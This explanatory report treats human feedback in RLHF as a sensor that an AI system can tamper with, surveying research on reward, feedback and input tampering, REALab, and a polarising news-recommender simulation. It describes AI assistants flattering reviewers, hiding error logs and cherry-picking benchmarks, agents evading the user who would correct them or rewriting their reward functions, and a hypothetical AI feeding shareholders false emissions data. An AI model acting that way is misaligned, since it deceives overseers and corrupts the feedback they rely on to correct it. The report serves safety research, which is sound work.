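# Human Feedback as a Sensor That Can Be Tampered With, and Where Persuasion Becomes Tampering

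## A person's feedback as a measurement

Human feedback is a record of what people think of an AI system's work, such as an approval, a score, or a choice between two answers. Developers train systems on it and rely on it to decide whether finished work is good enough to use. The feedback stands in for something else, such as whether a program works or whether a user got what she wanted, much as a thermometer reading stands in for the temperature of a room. Anyone who wants a high reading can heat the room or hold a match under the thermometer. Similarly, an AI system rewarded for people's approval can gain by doing better work or by changing the people who judge it. The human case is harder because people should respond to some of what they hear, as when a reviewer changes her mind after a good argument.

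In this report, an *overseer* is any person whose judgment developers use to train an AI system or to correct or approve its work, and a *rater* is an overseer who compares or scores outputs. The *target quantity* is what the feedback should measure, either a fact about the work or something the overseer wants.

### How judgments become rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program takes actions, receives a number (the reward) and adjusts itself so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. For most useful work, nobody knows how to write down such a score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. A designer can write a simple reward that roughly captures the task, but the robot will often maximize that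 reward without doing what the designer wanted.

The researchers instead learned the reward from people. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of a program playing an Atari game or moving a simulated robot, and asked which clip was better. Each answer took three to five seconds. The researchers then fitted a second neural network, the reward model, to predict the contractors' choices, and trained the program to score well on the reward model. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

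The link between scores and choices is one formula. Write r(A) for the score that the reward model gives to output A. The probability that a rater prefers A to B is then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Only the difference between the two scores matters. If they are equal, the formula gives A a 50% chance of being chosen; a lead of one point raises that to about 73%, and a lead of three points to about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The researchers also assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes at a steady rate even when one clip is far better. With that correction, the predicted probability never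 exceeds 95%, however large the lead.

For language models the procedure is much the same. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks it into four steps: people rank a model's outputs, developers combine the rankings where several people judged the same output, build a reward model from the result, and use that model to fine-tune the language model. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train on the rankings directly, but they depend on the raters just as much.

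The formula has a term for the quality of the output, r(A), but none for how the output looked to the person judging it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that if raters see everything that happened and choose as the formula assumes, unlimited comparisons determine the true total reward of every course of action, up to a constant that doesn't affect which one is best. The paper then changes one assumption, so that the rater sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and compares the rewards she *expects* given that belief. Ordinary RLHF, applied to her choices, recovers how good the work looks to her. In the paper's example, an assistant installs software and can divert error messages so that they never reach the screen. If the rater takes a clean screen as a good sign, training favours hiding the errors.

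### The overseer as an instrument

Electropedia's *sensor* (2001), an entry in an online dictionary of electrical engineering, defines a sensor as the part of an instrument that the measured quantity affects directly and that produces a signal related to that quantity's value. The signal is useful only if someone knows how it relates to the value. Calibration establishes this relation, and NPL India's *Thesaurus*, a list of measurement terms, describes it in two steps. The first step compares the instrument's readings, under specified conditions, with standards of known value, such as ice water and boiling water for a thermometer. The second uses the relation found in the first to convert later readings into results.

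The psychologist Daniel Kahneman said on the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Beyond cognitive biases* (2021) that human judgment is also measurement. He described the mind as an instrument that assigns an object a value on a scale, as when a judge passes sentence or a doctor makes a diagnosis. Its errors, like those of other instruments, are noise and bias. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein suggest a one-minute test that shows both. You start a stopwatch and, without looking at it, try to press the lap button every ten seconds, five times. The scatter of the five laps is noise, and the gap between their average and ten seconds is bias.

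Kahneman explained to Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* that mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared. Suppose raters scoring essays on a 100-point scale give six points too many on average, and their errors have a standard deviation of eight points. The mean squared error is 36 + 64 = 100, so a typical error is ten points.

| Term | Thermometer | Overseer reviewing code |
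|---|---|---|
| Target quantity | Temperature of the room | Whether the code works, or whether it is what she wants |
| Reading | Number on the display | Her recorded verdict |
| Calibration | Check against ice water and boiling water | Check her verdicts on code with known faults |
| Noise | Readings scatter in a steady room | She, or a colleague, judges the same code differently on another day |
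| Bias | Always two degrees high | Approves too readily |
| Influence quantity | Sunlight on the casing | Fatigue, mood, a persuasive cover note |
| Drift | Slow ageing of the parts | Standards that slip over months |

An "influence quantity", the least familiar and most useful term in the table, is something that changes how a reading relates to the measured quantity without changing the quantity itself. Kahneman's example on the podcast was that physicians prescribe antibiotics more often in the afternoon, when they are tired and give in more easily to patients' requests, although the infections are the same. With people, influence quantities act through what researchers call the overseer's *cognitive state*, meaning the beliefs, preferences, moods and standards that affect a judgment. A calibration made in one state may not hold in another. If a company tests its reviewers on a quiet morning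 with unannotated code, it learns little about how they will judge code that arrives with a sales pitch.

Noise is also much easier to find than bias. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman and his co-authors describe looking at a shooting target from behind, where the bullseye is hidden. The viewer can see how scattered the holes are, but not how far off-centre. An organisation can therefore measure how much its judges disagree without knowing who is right. Kahneman did so at an insurance company, where executives expected two underwriters pricing the same risk to differ by about 10%. According to Nesterak, the actual difference was about 55%.

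RLHF developers often skip even this easy check. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review in which most of the major RLHF papers gave no statistics on agreement between raters in their methods sections. Agreement also would not reveal an error that the raters share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this point about raters whose working conditions have affected their emotional state: developers usually test a reward model on judgments they held back from training, and if those come from the same affected raters, the test cannot reveal the problem. The same applies when an AI system influences the raters. A system that learns a trick for winning approval will use it on everyone, so most of the damage should show up as bias, and the scatter might even shrink.

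A person giving feedback differs from a thermometer in that the system being measured can talk to them. In *REALab*, a report from the AI company DeepMind, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) say that a system learning from any feedback mechanism will be able to influence it. They imagine a personal assistant that gets its user hooked on games, because a hooked user is easier to predict and please, and so gives higher ratings. They call this tampering, but concede that the term is hard to define precisely, even though intuitions about particular cases are clear.

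### Feedback about facts and feedback about preferences

An overseer can answer "Does this program work?" and "Which of these two styles do you want?" on the same form, with the same two buttons. She can be wrong about whether the program works, but when she chooses a style, she is describing or deciding what she herself wants.

Food science has traditionally had trained assessors rate properties such as creaminess and ordinary consumers say what they like, as Ares and Varela describe in *Trained vs. consumer panels for analytical testing*. By convention neither panel did the other's job, since the trained assessors had learned to set aside their own likings and were too few to represent a market. Ares and Varela think the convention is too strict about consumers, because the averaged ratings of untrained consumers often match those of a trained panel. They also deny that trained assessors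 are really instruments, because their answers shift with context and the design of the test. Even so, how thick a dessert is and whether people enjoy it remain separate questions.

Coyne draws a related distinction for RLHF. Sometimes raters supply *evidence*, which gives developers a reason to believe something, such as that an answer is false. At other times they exercise *authority* as a representative group that decides how the system should behave. Their decision is then a reason to act whether or not it matches some independent standard. In a third model, raters merely extend the designers' own judgment to new cases. Coyne's scheme also helps with questions like "Would most people find this offensive?" This is a question of fact for the rater, because it is about other people's preferences and she can be mistaken about them.

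Preference feedback can still count as measurement. The measurement vocabulary from JCGM (2012), a joint committee of international standards bodies, lists the felt level of abdominal pain, on a scale from zero to five, as an example of a quantity that one can rank but not add. But error means something different for preferences. Kahneman defined noise as *unwanted* variability and told Nesterak that nobody should want all film reviewers to agree. Similarly, two code reviewers who disagree about style may both be reporting their preferences accurately, though they cannot both be right if they disagree about whether a patch loses data.

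People may not always have a preference to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of survey research in which people gave answers without holding opinions, or formed preferences on the spot from whatever was salient. For example, more people choose a treatment when it is described as having a "90% survival rate" than when it is described as having a "10% mortality rate". When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by about 13 points out of 100. The inconsistent raters had therefore pushed the results in a particular direction as well as adding noise, though this does not establish which verdict was better. The researchers accept that many comparisons rest on stable preferences, especially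 those between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one.

The most important factor in judging tampering is whether the quantity being measured is inside or outside the reviewer's mind. Talking to a reviewer can't change whether a patch loses data. But her preference between two styles is part of the same mind that produces her verdict, so one remark can change both the preference and the verdict.

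### Mara and the database patch

Mara is an engineer at an online shop. Two customers both bought the last unit of an item by clicking at the same moment, and an AI assistant has written a patch to the database code to prevent this. Mara approves or rejects the patch, and the assistant's developers add her verdict to its training data. Her review involves both a question of fact, whether the patch stops the double sales, and a question of preference, whether she wants this fast but hard-to-read patch or a slower, plainer one.

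The assistant could move her verdict in any of these ways:

- (a) It points to a failing test that she had overlooked.
- (b) It teaches her to read a concurrency trace, a log of which simultaneous operations touched which data and in what order. She then reads the patch's trace herself.
- (c) It clarifies an ambiguous instruction. Mara had asked it to "keep checkout fast", which could mean quick for each customer or able to serve many customers at once. The assistant sets out both readings and says which one the patch serves.
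- (d) It cites true but selected benchmarks: the four speed tests, out of twelve, in which the patch did well.
- (e) It describes the patch in a confident, polished tone, with the same content that a plain description would have had.
- (f) It flatters her, remarking just before she decides that few reviewers have her eye for good design.
- (g) It hides an error log, so that a faulty run looks clean on her screen.
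- (h) It argues that speed matters more than readability in checkout code. Mara had leaned towards readable code and comes round.
- (i) It exaggerates a danger, warning that a mistake here could erase every customer's records when the realistic worst case is a few more double sales. Alarmed, she checks the patch line by line and catches faults she would have missed.

The training data record only Mara's verdict, so an approval she gave because she could follow the trace is recorded the same way as one she gave because she felt flattered. A reward model fitted to these approvals will favour whatever preceded either kind. Whether the assistant told the truth is a poor test for tampering in the nine cases, because every figure in (d) is accurate, while the false warning in (i) makes Mara a better reviewer for the afternoon. Whether the assistant changed Mara herself is also a poor test, because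 it groups the lesson in (b) with the flattery in (f) and misses the hidden log in (g).

As a working definition, *tampering* is influence on the feedback process that breaks the conditions under which feedback was supposed to track its target. Formal work on reward signals defines the idea more exactly, and philosophers of manipulation disagree about what makes an influence illegitimate. Which of the nine damage the sensor, and by what standard?

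## What counts as tampering with a reward signal

Researchers first worked out what a damaged reward signal is for robots and grid worlds, where nobody has to decide whether an argument was fair. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, separate two numbers that ordinary reinforcement learning treats as one. The *intended reward* (they call it the true reward) is what the designers want the system to earn in a given state of the world. The *observed reward* is what the system actually receives. A corruption function C connects the two:

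observed reward in state s = C_s(intended reward in state s)

Where the channel works, C returns the intended reward unchanged. In one of the paper's examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so in the shower C turns every intended reward into the maximum, 1. The paper also covers corruption through people, since a system may deceive a supervisor or influence her inappropriately. Corruption is a harder problem than noise because the errors need not average out.

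They prove that without further assumptions no learner can reliably do well. Any world with rewards between 0 and 1 has a mirror image in which each intended reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function undoes the change. The learner observes exactly the same things in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both, and whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. The robot can't tell whether the shower reward is false and the reward for baking cakes is real, or the reverse. A system that sees only Mara's approvals has the same difficulty. The designers have to add information from outside the reward signal, such as a set of safe states (for example, when the robot is back in the lab) where they have made sure the reward is right.

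Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, ask what a system would do if it could choose how its inputs are corrupted. Their "delusion box" sits between the world and the agent's inputs. At every step the agent picks an ordinary action and a program for the box, which can rewrite whatever the world sends back. An agent that maximizes reward sets the box to always give it a reward of 1. It doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. If it expects an average reward of r without the box, it will use the box once it puts the probability that the box exists above 1/(2 − r), which is two thirds when r is a half. Agents built to reach a goal or to predict their inputs use the box too. Only an agent built to learn about its environment has no lasting reason to use it, because it learns little from inputs it wrote itself.

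These models show that observed reward can differ from intended reward, and that a reward-maximizing agent may have reason to cause the difference. But C measures only the size of that difference, and it is the same kind of function whether the robot broke a good sensor or the designers wrote a bad scoring rule.

### Reading a causal influence diagram

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, look instead at what the agent affects in getting its reward. They use causal influence diagrams, in which a square is a decision the agent makes, a diamond is a reward it tries to maximize, and a circle is anything else that varies. A solid arrow means one thing may affect another. A dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it makes that decision.

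The diagrams help to find an agent's *instrumental goals*. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its observed reward. Influencing something can be an instrumental goal only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward in the diagram.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a content recommender that is rewarded for clicks. The posts it chooses influence the user's opinions, and the posts and opinions together determine her clicks. Her opinions after reading lie on a causal path from posts to clicks, so influencing them may be an instrumental goal. Her earlier opinions also affect her clicks, but the posts cannot change those, so influencing them cannot be an instrumental goal.

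An arrow from opinions to clicks means only that clicks can depend on opinions. A particular user might click on cat videos whatever her opinions are. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive, if it has no path from the choice of posts through opinions to clicks, but it can't prove that one exists. In *Agent Incentives*, a diagram with such a path "admits" an incentive, meaning that at least one set of numbers compatible with the arrows would produce it. To establish the incentive, one needs the numbers and a counterfactual: would the choice of posts still change the expected number of clicks if it could affect them only through the user's opinions?

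The same definition excludes side effects. If a recommender's best policy for winning clicks also makes users sleep badly, but their sleep doesn't affect clicks, then harming their sleep is not an instrumental goal of the recommender. The diagrams also cannot show which of two incentives is stronger, and their accuracy depends on how well the person drawing them knows which variables affect which.

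### Tampering with the function and tampering with its inputs

A typical reward process has an implemented reward function, usually a computer program, that takes in information about the world and outputs a number. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the function from tampering with the information.

The user assumes, perhaps implicitly, that certain conditions will hold and that under them the implemented reward function will match the one she intends, now or eventually. An agent commits *reward function tampering* if it influences the function by making one of those conditions fail. For example, some versions of a Super Mario game have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular moves, and a capable agent could use this bug to set its own score.

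*Feedback tampering* occurs when the agent interferes with how people train or correct the reward function. In the paper's hypothetical example, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer works out how to write its own update, with a reward function that always returns the maximum reward. This category is the closest to RLHF, where developers fit an implemented reward function, the reward model, to raters' choices.

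In *input tampering*, the agent corrupts the reward function's inputs without changing the function itself. For example, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and it stops driving. Some changes to the inputs are harmless, as when a robot that shares its camera with its reward function changes the view by turning its head. The definition therefore allows an *intended range of variation* in how the observations relate to the task-relevant features of the world. The agent tampers if it pushes that relationship outside the range.

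The definition of tampering has to mention the features that matter for the task. If the agent holds a photograph of a diamond in front of the camera, the camera still accurately shows what is in front of it, so its relationship to the world as a whole hasn't changed. Something has gone wrong only because the designers cared about diamonds, not photographs.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues work these definitions through in a small grid world. An agent pushes rocks and diamonds around by walking into them, and its task is to bring diamonds, but no rocks, to a goal area. At each time step it observes the reward

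R = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

The two parameters, written Θ, are each either +1 or −1. The intended values are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but they start reversed, so the agent earns reward for rocks. A user stands on one square and sets both parameters to their intended values if the agent passes over it. Each parameter also has a tile that flips its sign when the agent steps on it.

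With one diamond and two rocks on the grid, the equation gives these rewards per time step once the objects are in place:

| What the agent does | Θ_diamond, Θ_rock | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the user, then delivers the diamond | +1, −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Walks around the user, then delivers both rocks | −1, +1 | 2 | −2 |
| Walks around the user, steps once on the diamond tile, then delivers everything | +1, +1 | 3 | −1 |

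A standard agent, which maximizes observed reward, makes both parameters positive and collects everything. Everitt and colleagues count this as tampering because of two conditions that they wrote down for the grid: the agent doesn't walk around the user, and it doesn't visit the parameter tiles. The agent in the middle row of the table breaks the first of these without altering anything. It merely keeps away from the person who would have corrected it. (Much of the paper is about agent designs that remove the incentive to do any of this.)

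In a second version of the grid, the agent and its reward function see only four squares near the agent. Two special tiles add a fake diamond or a fake rock to the view, like a picture taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by filling all four squares with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area. The reward function's parameters stay correct throughout.

### The blanks that the designer fills

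Both definitions depend on choices by the designer that the mathematics does not provide. She chooses the set of permitted state-action pairs that formally make up the conditions for the reward function, and she chooses the intended range of variation. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that reward function tampering cannot be determined in a standard Markov decision process, the usual model of states, actions and rewards. Without its labels, the grid is a puzzle in which certain squares change how much reward the objects give. Stepping once on the diamond tile, so that diamonds and rocks both give reward, is then good play, like hitting the pinball target that doubles the bonus before going for the bonus.

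This is easy for a grid, because two short rules fill in the blank. A thermometer's maker does something similar by stating the temperatures and humidity in which the instrument works, and can test that statement against ice water. It is harder to state such conditions for Mara.

It is unclear which part of the model the rater corresponds to. Her verdicts update the reward model, so she resembles the user who corrects the parameters, and interfering with her verdicts would be feedback tampering. But she also resembles the reward function, because she turns what she sees into a verdict. On that reading, hiding the error log is input tampering, and flattering her resembles stepping on a parameter tile. The problem with this reading is that teaching her to read a concurrency trace also resembles stepping on the tile, because it too changes how she turns what she sees into a verdict.

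The two simplest conditions are that the assistant tell Mara nothing false and that it leave her unchanged, but they sort the nine cases badly. The designers could instead require that she judge as she would if she knew all the relevant facts. This works fairly well when she is judging whether the patch stops the double sales. It helps less when she is judging whether checkout code should be fast or readable, since she might know everything about both versions and still prefer either one depending on who argued with her last.

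The range of variation for what Mara sees is no easier to define. A fair summary of a 4,000-line log is presumably inside it, and a blank screen where the errors should be is outside. Showing her four of twelve speed tests falls somewhere in between, and whether that is acceptable probably depends on whether she knows there were twelve.

For their personal assistant, Kumar and colleagues set the true reward to the user's satisfaction according to her "idealized preferences prior to any manipulation". This is a sensible description of what one would want to measure, but it is circular as a definition of tampering, because one must already know which influences are manipulation to say what her preferences were before any of it.

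The reward function can also go wrong when the overseer works perfectly. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, trained a language model so that, on prompts containing the phrase "can you", its better answers tended to mention "AI" and its worse ones did not. They then ran RLHF on it, mostly with GPT-4.1 in place of human raters. In a survey with human raters, an answer with the keyword beat one without it in 36% of the pairs, and the reverse happened in 1.3%. The preference was for quality, and when two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 picked the one without the keyword 79% of the time. But a choice between two answers doesn't show why it was made, and the reward model trained on these choices gave the higher score to the version with "AI" in 77% of matched pairs. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of answers containing the word from 19% to 100%.

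Nobody deceived these raters or changed their minds. If the designers' only condition was that raters judge quality accurately, that condition held and there was no tampering. If they also assumed that irrelevant features would not correlate with quality in the answers shown to raters, the model broke that condition, and Hahm and colleagues are right to call this tampering. The researchers deliberately built the correlation into the model, so their experiment shows how RLHF affects such a model, not how often one arises. Still, a list of conditions for human feedback would have to cover which answers people judge as well as their state of mind while judging.

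### Tampering as more corruption than usual

REALab, the simulated environment that Kumar and colleagues built for studying tampering, uses a count instead of the list of conditions. Feedback travels through *registers*, which are physical objects in the simulated world, rather than through a separate reward channel. A typical register is a pair of blocks that stores a value as the distance between them along one axis. The feedback provider, which stands in for a human supervisor, writes a value by moving one of the blocks. The agent then reads the distance, but it can also push the blocks or carry them off.

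Corruption is the difference between the value written and the value read. A companion paper, *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), likewise measures it as the difference between true and observed feedback. Under REALab's definition, agents tamper if they produce more corruption in total over many runs than baseline agents do. A single knocked block doesn't prove tampering, because the agent may have been exploring at random or the environment might have disturbed the block anyway. Kumar and colleagues also say they have no principled way to distinguish active tampering from a failure to keep the feedback mechanism working. They therefore recommend comparing agents on both corruption and task performance.

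Agents behaved very differently in an apple-collecting task. An agent trained on immediate reward ignored the apples, went straight to the registers and carried them away, because moving a register changed its observed reward far more than collecting an apple did. Another agent received advice on the long-term value of each action and chose the action with the highest immediate reading. It gathered apples as intended until its route took it next to a register, which it then picked up. An agent trained to imitate a demonstrator left the registers alone.

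This definition is useful for human feedback because it doesn't require anyone to judge whether a particular cover note was fair or whether the assistant meant to mislead. Suppose a company tracks 1,000 patches from each of two assistants doing comparable work and later learns which patches were sound. Mara and her colleagues misjudged 50 of the patches presented by a plain assistant and 120 of those presented by a new one. By REALab's standard, the new assistant tampers, even if nobody can identify the sentence that caused the extra errors.

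But the simulator stores the value the feedback provider wrote before the agent touched the blocks, and no one has the equivalent number for Mara. The company got around this by waiting to see which patches failed, but no later result would settle her choice between a fast patch and a readable one. The comparison also depends on its baseline. If the plain assistant already flatters its reviewers, a new one that flatters them equally will pass. The designer therefore also has to choose the baseline, and a lenient choice can hide tampering.

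Kumar and colleagues also point out that the boundary of the feedback mechanism may be hard to draw. The personal assistant in their example might enlarge the text on its user's screen, which is ordinary help. But if the larger text makes part of the satisfaction survey easier to miss, it also changes the feedback.

### Gaming a badly specified reward

Tampering also differs from *gaming*, in which a system exploits a flaw already in the reward function. The corrupted-reward framework covers both. Its best-known example is a boat-racing program that circled in a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets for points, and lost every race. This was gaming because the program left the scoring rule unchanged, and the rule its designers had written gave more points for circling than for racing.

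For Kumar and colleagues, gaming exploits a mismatch between the feedback function and the intended task, while tampering creates a mismatch between the feedback someone gave and the feedback the system received. The two need different remedies. A better scoring rule would have fixed the boat race, but it would not stop a robot that can reach the scoreboard from altering it. The line between gaming and tampering is not sharp, however. Everitt and colleagues treat input tampering as a special kind of gaming because the agent fools a function without changing it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) similarly separates flawed reward signals from environments with bugs or missing constraints, and calls the boundary "necessarily fuzzy" because rewards and environment together specify the task.

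*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) warns that two often-cited experiments on language models measured related but distinct things. Bondarenko and colleagues (2025) found reasoning models gaming their task specifications. Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models on a series of tasks that were progressively easier to game, and found that some then tampered in the strict sense, rewriting their own reward function without having been trained to do so. The curriculum was artificial, and the tampering occurred in under 1% of trials in environments held out from training, but further training against gaming did not eliminate it.

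With a human reviewer, gaming and tampering are hard to separate even in a single case. Suppose Mara has always approved confidently written work too readily. An assistant that adopts a confident tone is then gaming her, because it exploits a flaw she already had. But if the tone makes her relax and skip checks she would otherwise have done, the assistant has changed how she judges during the review, which looks like tampering. For a computer program, one could settle this by checking whether its source code had changed. That test doesn't work for Mara, because she has no source code and reading even the plainest cover note changes something in her head.

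## Whether changing a judgment has the same causal structure as corrupting a sensor

Mara has no source code to inspect, but her mind still lies on the causal path between the assistant's output and its reward. Suppose the assistant earns one point each time she approves a patch. The argument that she is in the same position as a camera has three premises:

1. The assistant's reward depends on her verdict.
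2. Her verdict depends on her cognitive state as well as on the patch.
3. What the assistant writes affects her cognitive state.

If all three are true, the assistant's output affects its reward through Mara. The causal structure is the same for a robot that earns reward when a room looks tidy on camera.

| | Path through the work | Path through the instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Robot with a camera | action → room → image → reward | action → camera → image → reward |
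| Assistant with a reviewer | output → patch → verdict → reward | output → Mara's cognitive state → verdict → reward |

The premises are hard to deny. Training on approval makes the reward depend on a judgment by design, and *AI Finds A Way* describes RLHF and similar methods as merely moving the target of optimization to the evaluator. Judgments depend on the judge's state, as when tired physicians prescribe differently. The assistant can affect that state through language, which *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) warns can be a convincing medium for manipulating human judgment. RLHF adds a reward model between the verdict and the reward, so a flattering note increases the reward only later.

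A causal diagram admits an incentive in the sense of *Agent Incentives* if it contains either path through the instrument, whether the variable on that path represents a lens or a person. Everitt and colleagues apply their result to computer scientist Stuart Russell's worry that an advanced system would manipulate either its objective function or its human overseer to obtain reward. In their analysis, both kinds of manipulation involve the same kind of incentive.

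A calculation can compare the two paths. Suppose 70% of the assistant's patches work, and Mara approves 90% of the working ones and 40% of the faulty ones. Her overall approval rate is then 75%. Better engineering that makes 80% of the patches work would raise it to 80%. Flattery that gets her to approve 70% of the faulty patches would raise it to 84% without any change to the code. Training on her approvals would therefore favour the flattery.

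Kumar and colleagues take the comparison literally, using movable blocks in their simulator to represent a human feedback provider. They argue that changing the function that produces feedback is no different from changing its output at every step, provided the agent observes the same feedback. Pushing one of the two blocks corrupts the feedback until the provider writes the next value, while pushing the other corrupts every later reading as well. The first is like putting Mara in a good mood for one review, and the second is like permanently lowering her standards.

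### Part of the reward or part of the world

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, accept that such a path exists but deny that it amounts to reward tampering. They studied systems that recommend news and social media posts and earn reward for clicks. Fixed code converts clicks into reward, so a click earns one point whatever has happened to the user's opinions. But the recommender can change how likely the user is to click. In the standard model of reinforcement learning, that likelihood belongs to the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after each action. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore call manipulation of the user *transition tampering*, and the recommender's version *user tampering*.

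They give the example of two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The recommender has identical records for both, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Users' actual opinions, which the recommender cannot see, therefore affect what they click next, and earlier recommendations may have affected those opinions.

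The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) instead lists influencing the users who train a learned reward model as one kind of reward tampering. Everitt and colleagues mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms stir users' emotions to get more likes. They say that if this is true and the intended task is to serve useful content, present-day algorithms already tamper with their reward process.

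Much of this disagreement comes from looking at different training arrangements. If Mara's employer gives the assistant one point per approval, the reward rule stays fixed and flattery changes the transitions. If the employer fits a reward model to her approvals, her verdicts help set the reward function, and the same flattery changes that function. Kasirzadeh and Evans include a mixed case in an appendix, where the designer also rewards the time a user spends on an article. They add a second hidden user variable, which affects the observations that determine the reward. In all these arrangements, the system's output can affect the reward through a person, so the objection does not defeat the argument that changing a judgment has the same causal structure as corrupting a sensor.

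The classification does matter for choosing a remedy. Everitt and colleagues describe several agent designs that remove the incentive to corrupt a reward function, and Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that three of them fail for recommenders:

- One agent judges the future by its current reward function, but plans around the fact that later versions of itself may use a different one.
- Another treats what the user does or says as evidence about a fixed intended reward.
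- A third uses the reward function it would have learned if it had followed some harmless policy.

According to Kasirzadeh and Evans, all three need a condition called *uninformativity*, meaning that what the user really wants has no direct effect on the next state of the world. This is plausible in the grid of rocks and diamonds, where the user's wishes don't move the rocks. But a recommender's state consists largely of recorded clicks, which the user's wishes cause. Designers could meet the condition by deleting the clicks from the state, but then the recommender could not learn which recommendations work.

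A fourth design avoids this condition by first building a model of the user's preferences, then rewarding the system for the clicks the model predicts. Changing the actual user therefore no longer increases the system's reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans think this could carry over in principle, but they see an unsolved problem. If a user becomes interested in politics on her own, a system that relies on a frozen model will keep recommending as though she hadn't. If the developers update the model from her behaviour, it will also reflect changes the recommender caused, unless they can tell which changes those are.

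The grid also has a fixed intended reward, whereas what a person wants can change. An informal analysis on an AI safety forum adds this possibility to Everitt and colleagues' diagrams by letting the intended reward depend on human beliefs that the agent can affect. An agent that treats feedback as evidence about what people want can then gain by changing what they want. An agent that plans around future updates may instead have an incentive to stop people from changing their minds. In the forum's example, an AI system runs a company for shareholders who want only profit. They would also care about emissions if they saw new evidence that the company contributes to global warming, so the system can protect its current objective by giving them false emissions data, a form of tampering that keeps their judgment the same. The analysis is a sketch without experiments, but it identifies incentives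 that do not appear in a diagram with a fixed intended reward.

### The news recommender simulation

Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested whether a learning algorithm would find the path through the user. Their simulated recommender makes 30 recommendations per episode, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns one point per click. Each episode begins with one of five users, who start with these probabilities of clicking:

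| User | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

The researchers added one rule for how users change. When a left-wing user receives a right-wing article, the simulation multiplies her probability of clicking on left-wing articles by a random factor that averages more than 1. Likewise, left-wing articles make right-wing users more likely, on average, to click on right-wing articles. Centrists do not change, and no click probability can rise above 75%. The recommender's only inputs are how many articles it has shown from each source and how many of them the user clicked.

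Polarising a user can increase total clicks. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each right-wing article raised a strong-left user's probability of clicking on left-wing articles by exactly 10%. Showing her 30 left-wing articles would produce 12 clicks on average. Showing her seven right-wing articles first would lose a few early clicks but raise the probability to its 75% ceiling, and the 23 left-wing articles that followed would bring the total to about 18.

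The algorithm learned a strategy of this kind. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the episode recommending centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the user's type. In the second quarter it recommended mostly right-wing articles, despite their low click rate. For the second half it recommended left-wing articles, which the user was now more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users and catered to centrists, whom it could not polarise. The pattern also appeared with four users who were not included in training, and again when the researchers retrained the system.

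Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a recommender *exploits* user tampering if it makes a recommendation that the same training would not have produced in a world where recommendations did not affect users' preferences. Recommending the right-wing articles to left-wing readers meets this definition, because in that world it would only have lost clicks.

Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the strategy with two simple baselines. One recommended at random throughout. The other recommended at random for the first ten steps and then stuck with the source that had earned the most clicks per article. The second earned about as much as the learned strategy, and they take this as evidence that policies which don't exploit tampering could earn similar rewards. But ten random choices among three sources will show a left-wing user about three right-wing articles, so this baseline also polarises her, by accident.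 The comparison therefore does not show how much a recommender could earn without polarising anyone.

The experiment shows that ordinary training can find a causal path through the user when one exists. It cannot show that real users have such a path, because the researchers wrote the polarisation rule themselves, basing it loosely on field studies of social media. A 2020 review by Kumar and colleagues noted that most large-scale experiments had found that recommendation algorithms had a fairly mild effect on political polarisation, with results in both directions.

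### An instrument that needs an explanation

A camera works without any help from the robot, whereas Mara may be unable to judge the patch until the assistant explains it. She may need to know which of two meanings of "fast" the assistant used, or how to read a concurrency trace. If the developers cut every path from the assistant's output to her cognitive state, they will protect her from flattery but also leave her judging a patch she doesn't understand.

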